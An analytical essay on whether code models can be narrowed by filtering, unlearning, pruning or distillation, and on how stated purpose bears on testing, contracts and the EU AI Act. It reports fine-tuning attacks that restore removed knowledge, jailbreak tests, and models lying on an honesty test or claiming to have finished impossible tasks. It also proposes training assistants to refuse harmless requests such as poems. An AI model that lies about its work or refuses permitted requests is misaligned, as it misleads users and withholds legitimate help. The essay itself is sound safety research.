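The most direct way to get a model that can only program is to teach it nothing else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show that training on one narrow skill can fail even when that skill is all the developer wants. They trained small networks to report whether selected positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. Four switches at the start of each string each selected four positions, so the network had to check four digits with one switch on and sixteen with all four on.

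None of 40 networks trained only on the sixteen-digit problem learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included the four-digit problems, 27 of 40 learned the sixteen-digit one, typically within 200 million examples. This is probably because they first learned to solve the four small problems and then combined the answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Code repositories contain both easy and hard programs, so a model trained only on code still gets simple material to build on. The experiment is a good reason not to narrow the training data too much, but it doesn't show that a programming model has to learn history or cooking.

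### Leaving one subject out of pretraining

A developer can also keep the training data broad but leave out a chosen subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two and were kept. A strict filter deleted all the others. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

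The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. On a test that required judging each possible answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the removed subject. They showed no loss on tests of other subjects, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. None of these tests required writing code, so the effect on programming is unknown, though ordinary programming seems unlikely to depend on knowledge of virology.

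O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the removed subject to test how easily the knowledge would return. They report that protections added after training usually fail within several hundred steps, whereas the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material. The documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

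This obstacle would hardly exist for ordinary subjects. Someone who wanted to teach a code model history or letter-writing could download as much text as they liked and would pay only for the computing.

Filtering can also target individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used a classifier to identify the medical tokens. In one version, the model still saw those tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

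The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on two medical examinations, but did not get noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or the humanities.

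The filtered models still answered health questions, but a language model grader rated their answers about ten times lower for correctness. A company that removes medical knowledge from a code assistant and does nothing else may therefore make it give worse medical advice. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model can still learn to refuse medical questions, and that it generalises from refusal training better than an unfiltered one. So a developer can remove the knowledge and also train the model to refuse.

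### Why English is harder to filter than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of the training documents. Other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text. Models trained without it were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because behaving badly requires no particular facts. The ability to write English is even more widespread in the data, since a model can learn some of it from almost every document.

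A model can learn some of a language from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 could produce basic French when given suitable prompts, although it was trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French. Code repositories contain far more English than GPT-2's training data contained French, and a model needs that English to learn what programmers mean by their requests.

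A model can also use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject. Adding circuit breakers prevented this for the biology questions, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Coding agents can fetch web pages and read the user's files, so an agent with little knowledge of employment law could still summarise a contract in the project folder.

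### Unlearning after training

Only organisations that train models from scratch can filter the pretraining data. Others have to try to remove abilities from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One way to do this is to train circuit breakers on examples of the unwanted knowledge instead of off-topic requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version in which the training process repeatedly disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model learns to suppress it even under these disturbances.

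Before the models were tampered with, unlearning and filtering gave similar results. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, filtering did slightly better when the models judged each answer separately, and both had little effect on general ability. But Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, and they argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has produced it.

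Unlearning can also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The problem would probably be severe for a code assistant limited to software, because removing its ability to write letters would conflict with preserving its ability to write READMEs.

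A developer can prepare for removal during pretraining instead. Gradient routing, a method Michaud and colleagues mention, steers what the model learns about a subject into chosen parts of the network, which the developer can delete later. *DETER* reports that SGTM, a method of this kind, resists adversarial fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when the training data is imperfectly labeled. That could be useful for a code assistant, because people disagree about which documents relate to programming.

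### Pruning the network

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller and cheaper to run. It would also work as scope control if the parts needed for programming were separate from the rest. Michaud and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, with Python as the skill to keep. The idea is to give each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, a score based on the model's prediction penalty on Python text:

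score = | average penalty with the neuron − average penalty without it |

Measuring this by deleting each neuron in turn would take too long in a language model, so the team estimated the scores from the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the parameters affect the penalty. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons and then trained the model on more Python.

The penalty rose quickly as more neurons were removed, but a fairly small amount of extra training brought it back down, even after pruning 80% of the neurons in the affected layers. For a given final size and amount of data, pruning produced better Python models than training from scratch did. The researchers call this result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

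It is much less clear that pruning removes anything else. The team did not test the pruned models outside Python. They found that deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, once both networks had recovered. If Llama had separate neurons for Python, choosing carefully which neurons to delete should have worked better.

Experiments with the odd-or-even task also suggest that skills overlap. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated skills and pruned them as hard as they could while keeping one. In many networks, a little further training brought back part of the other skill. They could prevent this by training the network before pruning with an extra penalty:

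R = Σ over neurons √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

This method pushes the weights of whole neurons to zero unless the wanted skill depends on them. Afterward, the other skill did not return, however much of the network was pruned. The same may not be true of a language model's English, especially if the recovery training uses Python files full of English comments. A pruned code model might cost less to run but still be able to write a letter.

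### Distilling a smaller model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigns, not just from the token that actually came next. At each position its penalty is

Σ p(teacher) × log( p(teacher) / p(student) )

summed over all the tokens on the list, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the developer uses only programming text, the student gets no direct practice in anything else, although it still learns whatever English that text contains.

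Michaud and colleagues distilled small Python models from Llama-3.1-8B and found this less efficient than pruning. But distillation has an advantage for removing abilities. The student starts from scratch and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has no old parameters in which a suppressed ability could remain. Rathi and Radford report that when Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had undergone unlearning into a new network, the new network matched one trained only on permitted data. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning to try to restore the ability, so the result is encouraging but small in scale. Distillation also requires training another model.

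### Removing hacking from a model that programs

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a removal experiment on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier model Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

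Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as Linux. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a competing open model from DeepSeek.

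Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points. The removal prevented fewer than 10 of those, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The likely reason the removal did not prevent more is that hacking relies mostly on abilities that a good programmer also needs, such as finding a mistake in unfamiliar code and working through a long task. A model that keeps those abilities will keep much of its skill at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks built for testing attacks.

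But one pair of models can't show how well filtering works in general. Both versions were built on Kimi K3, so any security knowledge from K3's pretraining was already there. The timing may matter a great deal, since *DETER* cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering is less effective at suppressing a subject when it starts later in training. Moonshot also changed two stages at once, so we can't tell from the scores which change had more effect. If the filter missed much of the security material, a better one might have lowered the score further. Two training runs can also differ somewhat by chance.

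The comparison with Kimi K3 is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. A US official has accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of such copying, but the explanation is still speculative. If it is right, K3's distillation accidentally left out hacking, and its 33.3% is lower than a model with its programming ability would normally score.

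The filtering appears to have reduced ordinary programming ability only modestly. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring the reduction properly would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. It would also be useful to know how much fine-tuning on security material brings the hacking score back to 90.5%, because anyone can now download the weights and fine-tune them. A stronger experiment would train several models with different amounts of security material removed at different stages, and test each on both hacking and ordinary programming.

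### What a code assistant needs to know

Any attempt to narrow a code assistant can make it worse at programming, and hacking is an extreme case. Suppose a programmer asks for a booking form that doesn't offer appointments on public holidays in Scotland. The code is simple, but the assistant has to understand the request and know that Scotland's public holidays differ from England's. Programs deal with payrolls, hospitals, chess and shipping, and a model that knows nothing about a subject will make mistakes in software for it. If a developer removed medical knowledge to prevent bad medical advice, the assistant would probably become less useful to people who write hospital software.

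It is hard to say how much worse a model would be at programming without its other abilities. Narrowly trained models have done well on short programming problems that state exactly what the program should do, but programmers at work often leave out what they assume everyone knows.

Michaud and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow models. They observe that coding assistants contain much knowledge they never need for coding, and suggest that a smaller network could do without it. In their view, if a model's general ability is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to transfer only the ones that matter for programming. But if that ability comes from a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

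### Where removal may be enough

A company that wants to limit a model to programming may only need one that does other tasks poorly. For autocompletion, it can train a small model from scratch, as JetBrains did with the first Mellum. Such a model needs enough English to follow comments but little knowledge of the world, and it returns only a few lines at a time. It might finish a sentence in a letter, but few people would choose it to write an essay or explain a disease.

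A larger assistant has to understand requests, so its developer could remove only dangerous knowledge. There is much better evidence for this approach than for removing general ability. The strict filter used by O'Brien and colleagues deleted less than a tenth of the documents and did not measurably reduce the model's other abilities. Very few programmers need to know how a virus becomes airborne. The developer could still train the assistant to refuse harmless requests, such as requests for poems, because a failure there would do the developer little harm.

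A provider that removes knowledge from a hosted model can still make exceptions for trusted users. Filtered models can use facts supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could give those users access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

Removing abilities is least promising for hacking, the dangerous subject closest to programming. Moonshot did not claim to have made Kimi K3.1 Pro harmless. According to Maier, it justified publishing the weights by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months.

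## What a stated purpose can settle in testing, contracts and law

A company that leaves a coding model's general abilities in place might argue that those abilities hardly matter for safety, because it sells the product for coding and customers will use it for that. By this reasoning, the company needs to test only for coding risks, such as malware and insecure programs. Companies have published versions of this argument, and it is partly right.

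### How purpose changes the risk

A product's purpose affects who uses it and what it can do. Few people turn to a code editor for comfort in a crisis, so a model that responds badly to people in crisis will hurt fewer of them there than in a popular chatbot. Coding agents also often run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes one that by default has no network access and lets the agent edit only files in the current project. An agent confined like this can't attack a website, however good it is at hacking.

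A sandbox limits what an agent does but not what it writes, and someone who wants instructions for growing a virus needs only the written reply. Users can also turn on network access, and some tools add to the risk. When xAI tested its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 for dangerous knowledge, it ran the tests inside an agent program because it expected search and other tools to make the model more capable (xAI, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, 2025).

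A coding purpose is a good reason to spend less on testing for common, mild harms, but a poor reason to skip tests for rare, severe ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and one in 100,000 of them asks for something harmful, which makes 100 people. Suppose also that a code assistant has a million users who are ten times less likely to ask, which leaves one person. That hundredfold reduction nearly solves the problem if the harm is an offensive reply, but even one person may be too many if the harm is a biological weapon. That person may also have chosen the code assistant because it refuses less often.

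The prediction that customers will stick to coding is doubtful too, since by mid-2026 between a fifth and a third of the users of OpenAI's agent Codex mainly used it for other work. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as not intended for conversational use, but the same day it promoted Codex for more than programming (Ars Technica, *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because preparing slides is very different from having a conversation about loneliness, but promoting Codex for other work also undermines the prediction that customers will use it only for code.

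A company's promise about how a model will be used can also be limited to the company's own products. OpenAI recommended using its Codex models only for agentic coding and promised not to put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a general chat application of its own. But it also planned to offer the model to outside developers, who could build chat applications with it.

Cost is a better argument for testing less. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to measure how experts score on one of its biology tests, and 12 for another. But most of that expense comes only once, and running existing questions on another model is much cheaper. Cost is therefore a better reason not to create new tests than not to repeat old ones.

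### Harmful comments from Codex

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI already looked beyond programming risks in 2021, when they examined the first Codex model. They could get it to write racist and otherwise harmful code comments, which they likened to what others had found in language models trained on internet data. Their main programming test could not have revealed the problem, because it involved running the code, and computers ignore comments.

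They also found bias in the programs themselves, whose structure could reflect stereotypes about gender, race or the form of people's names. For example, a sign-up page might reject anyone without a surname. This kind of harm is hard to classify as either a coding risk or a general one, which is a problem for any proposal to test only the coding risks.

Chen and colleagues wrote that it may help to filter the model's output, document its limits, design the interface carefully and require people to review the code. If a company hosts the model, they suggested that it may also help to vet users, restrict uses, monitor activity and limit how many requests each user can make. They also called for judging hazards in context, which gives purpose some weight. They concluded that Codex did not yet make malware much easier to write, but they based this on what the model could do at the time and expected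 later models to be more capable.

### What companies test in coding models

Developers now usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its safety tests and safeguards. The cards for six coding models show which results the companies measured afresh and which they carried over from a general model:

| Model | Harmful requests in conversation | Dangerous biology | Hacking |
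|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 (May 2025) | New tests | Carried over from o3 | Rating carried over from o3, new malware refusal tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | New tests | New tests | New tests |
| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | New tests | Carried over from GPT-5 | New tests |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | New tests | New tests | New tests |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | New tests | New tests | New tests |
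| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | New tests | New tests | New tests |

None of the six cards uses a model's stated purpose as a reason to skip general testing altogether. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that OpenAI tested how codex-1 handled harassment, self-harm and other sensitive subjects because "it can operate conversationally", even though OpenAI did not expect people to use it as a general chatbot. xAI gave almost the same reason for repeating most of the tests it had run on its general model Grok 4, leaving out those for political bias, persuasion and flattery.

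OpenAI later gave purpose more weight in interpreting the results. It wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it did not believe the conversational tests reflected real-world risk for a coding model, though it published the results. A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than its predecessor on StrongReject, a test of prompts designed to get around refusals. OpenAI called the result acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation.

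OpenAI made no such allowance for biology. It treated every Codex model from GPT-5-Codex onwards as "High" in that area, a rating that brings extra safeguards. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat, the best result of any model in the comparison and close to the experts' 80%. The score is less surprising given that OpenAI says it trained the underlying general model on tasks in research and medicine as well as software.

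### When results carry over from a general model

Applying a general model's safety results to its coding version saves work and is often reasonable. More training on code is unlikely to teach a model virology, so if the general model is safe because it lacks such knowledge, the coding version probably is too. OpenAI's evidence for codex-1 was weaker than this argument, since it relied on similar performance to o3 on tests such as SWE-bench. Equal coding scores are poor evidence of equal knowledge, as DeepSeek's two models showed.

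Refusals carry over less reliably than knowledge from a general model to its coding version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, on questions about practical biology, GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for its coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, and 8.3% for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The gap appeared on only this test, and on the others every model refused less than 4% of the time. Still, a company that assumed the coding version would refuse as often as the general one would have been badly wrong on the biology questions.

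Hacking ability needs new tests because training on code can raise it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Codex improved significantly on hacking tests, though OpenAI still rated it below High. GPT-5.3-Codex later completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could no longer rule out a High level of cybersecurity ability, so it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first of its models to get that rating.

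The purpose argument is weaker for more recent models because their makers no longer describe them as coding models only. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, developed Grok 4.6 with the code editor company Cursor and presents it as a model for coding, engineering and office work. Its model card covers biology, hacking and mental health.

### Excusing a bad score

xAI made the boldest use of a coding purpose in the card for Grok Code Fast 1. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe, the model was dishonest on 71.9% of questions. xAI wrote that this posed no serious concern at present, because it intended the model for agentic coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant.

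xAI had recently published a risk framework with a limit for this test. As quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, the company would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time. Another version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the coding model exceeded the limit and that xAI did not directly acknowledge this. The Information later reported that xAI had broken its own policy.

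xAI's reasoning has some merit. It ran MASK without an agent program, so the score does not measure how often the model lies about code. But honesty matters in programming too. In early tests, OpenAI found that codex-1 often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. It admitted failure in 15% of a set of such cases before special training and in 85% afterwards. A similar test of Grok would have supported xAI's case better than an appeal to the model's purpose.

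Although xAI pretrained this model on a mixture focused on code, the card reports that it scored 28.7% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, above the human experts' 22.1%. It scored well below experts at finding errors in lab protocols. xAI's best argument for calling the overall risk low does not depend on the model's purpose, because it rests on Grok 4, which xAI had already released, being more capable in every dangerous subject xAI tested.

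California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 after xAI released its model, requires the largest AI companies to follow their own published safety policies, so breaking one now has legal consequences. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments, and therefore this law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI itself rated as a high cybersecurity risk. A company that wants more lenient limits for coding models would be wise to write them into its policy before a model exceeds the general limits.

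### What usage terms and licences can enforce

A company can also try to limit a model by contract. Usage policies list what customers may not do, and a company that hosts its model can look for violations. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described automated monitors that check prompts, tool calls and outputs for signs of hacking. OpenAI tracks strikes against each account, and experts review serious cases. Customers who often use the riskiest functions must verify their identity, and OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model.

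These measures all enforce a ban on harmful hacking. A company could use similar monitors to enforce a rule against anything except programming, but they would have the same trouble with borderline requests as any other filter. The company would also have to be willing to enforce the rule, and few would close a paying customer's account for drafting a wedding speech. An unenforced rule mostly helps the company disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong.

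A company can confine a coding subscription to approved tools. This is easier to check than a rule about purpose, because the company can require the program sending each request to identify itself. It can then block software that resells a cheap coding subscription as a general chatbot, much as developers once turned Chipotle's ordering assistant into a free language model. The check isn't perfect, because programs can imitate an approved tool. The rule also doesn't limit what customers ask for, so a customer can still request a letter to a landlord inside an approved editor.

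Licences for downloadable models are harder to enforce. Li and colleagues released StarCoder under a licence called OpenRAIL-M, which lets anyone use and share the model for free but forbids certain uses in "identified critical scenarios". These restrictions cover particular harms and do not limit the model to programming. The developers can't monitor downloaded copies, so they would have to learn of a violation from a complaint or a public product and then pursue it. The licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will do little to stop an anonymous user.

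### When EU law counts a code model as general-purpose

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a working product, such as an editor with a model inside. Purpose matters a great deal in the rules for systems but much less in those for models.

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so selling a model as a code assistant doesn't take it out of the category.

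The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower.

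A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count. Applied to three code models whose developers published the numbers, it gives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 0.93 × 10²³ FLOP |
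| Mellum | 4 billion | about 4 trillion | 0.96 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Mellum 2 | 2.5 billion | 10.66 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

StarCoderBase and the first Mellum are so close to the threshold that a more exact count could put either above it, while Mellum 2 is clearly above it. StarCoderBase and the first Mellum would both have been well above the draft threshold.

The Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP is only a starting point for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. According to a passage quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the guidelines give the example of a model trained to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds the threshold, but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently. Another passage describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. PYMNTS, a business news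 site, presents this as the definition of a general-purpose model, but it reads more like an example.

Most code assistants resemble the model trained on internet text much more than the transcription model. A small completion model like the first Mellum would be the best candidate for an exception. Its maker could argue that completing code is one narrow task, and the Commission could reply that a model able to continue a story or a letter does more than that. The answer would depend on how well the model does those other tasks, and the Act doesn't say what score counts as doing them "competently". In StarCoderBase's case, weak general knowledge would support the maker's argument, while near-normal reading comprehension would support the Commission's.

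### Who has to comply, and with what

A company that keeps a model inside its own application still has these duties, because the European Commission counts integration into an application as placing the model on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

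A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if its training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. StarCoder's extra training on 35 billion tokens of Python was about 3.5% of the original run, far below that limit. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was made by training a general model, already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, on 6 trillion more. An outside company that did this would have passed the limit and become a provider, but it would have had to document only its own changes and new data.

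The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are among the most capable, so it sets stricter rules for them, including risk assessments and incident reports. A provider can contest this presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities. Stating that the model is for coding would not help much, since a model that is among the best at programming may also be very good at hacking.

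For AI systems, the EU AI Act relies on "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software intended for sorting job applications is high-risk and has to meet strict requirements. A code editor normally is not high-risk, even if the model inside could sort applications just as well. But a customer who turns the editor into a recruitment system can take on the legal duties of that system's provider.

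The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Older models, such as StarCoder, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In late 2026, a company that relies on the exception for narrow models is taking a legal risk unless it can show that its model does little well outside its narrow task.

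### A code model sold only inside an editor

A hypothetical German company sells a code editor with its own model. The model has 8 billion parameters, and training it on 5 trillion tokens of code and web text took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Customers can reach it only through the editor, which offers completion, a chat box and an agent that can search the web. The terms allow only software work.

The company is unlikely to get an exception, because the model is above the threshold for general-purpose models and will write a letter or explain a disease in the chat box. The company will therefore probably have to meet the basic duties of a provider. The stricter rules start at about 40 times this model's compute, so they would not normally apply. The editor is not high-risk as long as the company presents it as a tool for programming.

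If the company instead licensed a general model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune it without becoming a provider of the model. The original developer would keep most of the duties, though customers would see the same editor and chat box in either case.

The company can reasonably do little testing for political persuasion or emotional dependence, provided it checks from time to time what customers actually ask. It should test the model's knowledge of dangerous biology at least once, with web search on and refusals switched off. If the model does no better than chance, later versions with only a little more training on code probably don't need the full set of biology tests. A company that licensed its model from another developer could reuse that developer's results on knowledge, but should test refusals itself after any fine-tuning.

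The restriction to software work would let the company close the account of someone who resells access or asks for help with a weapon, but it would not stop that person from opening another. If the company later published the model's weights, it would lose the editor's logs, sandbox and account controls, which provide most of the reasons for testing a coding product less.
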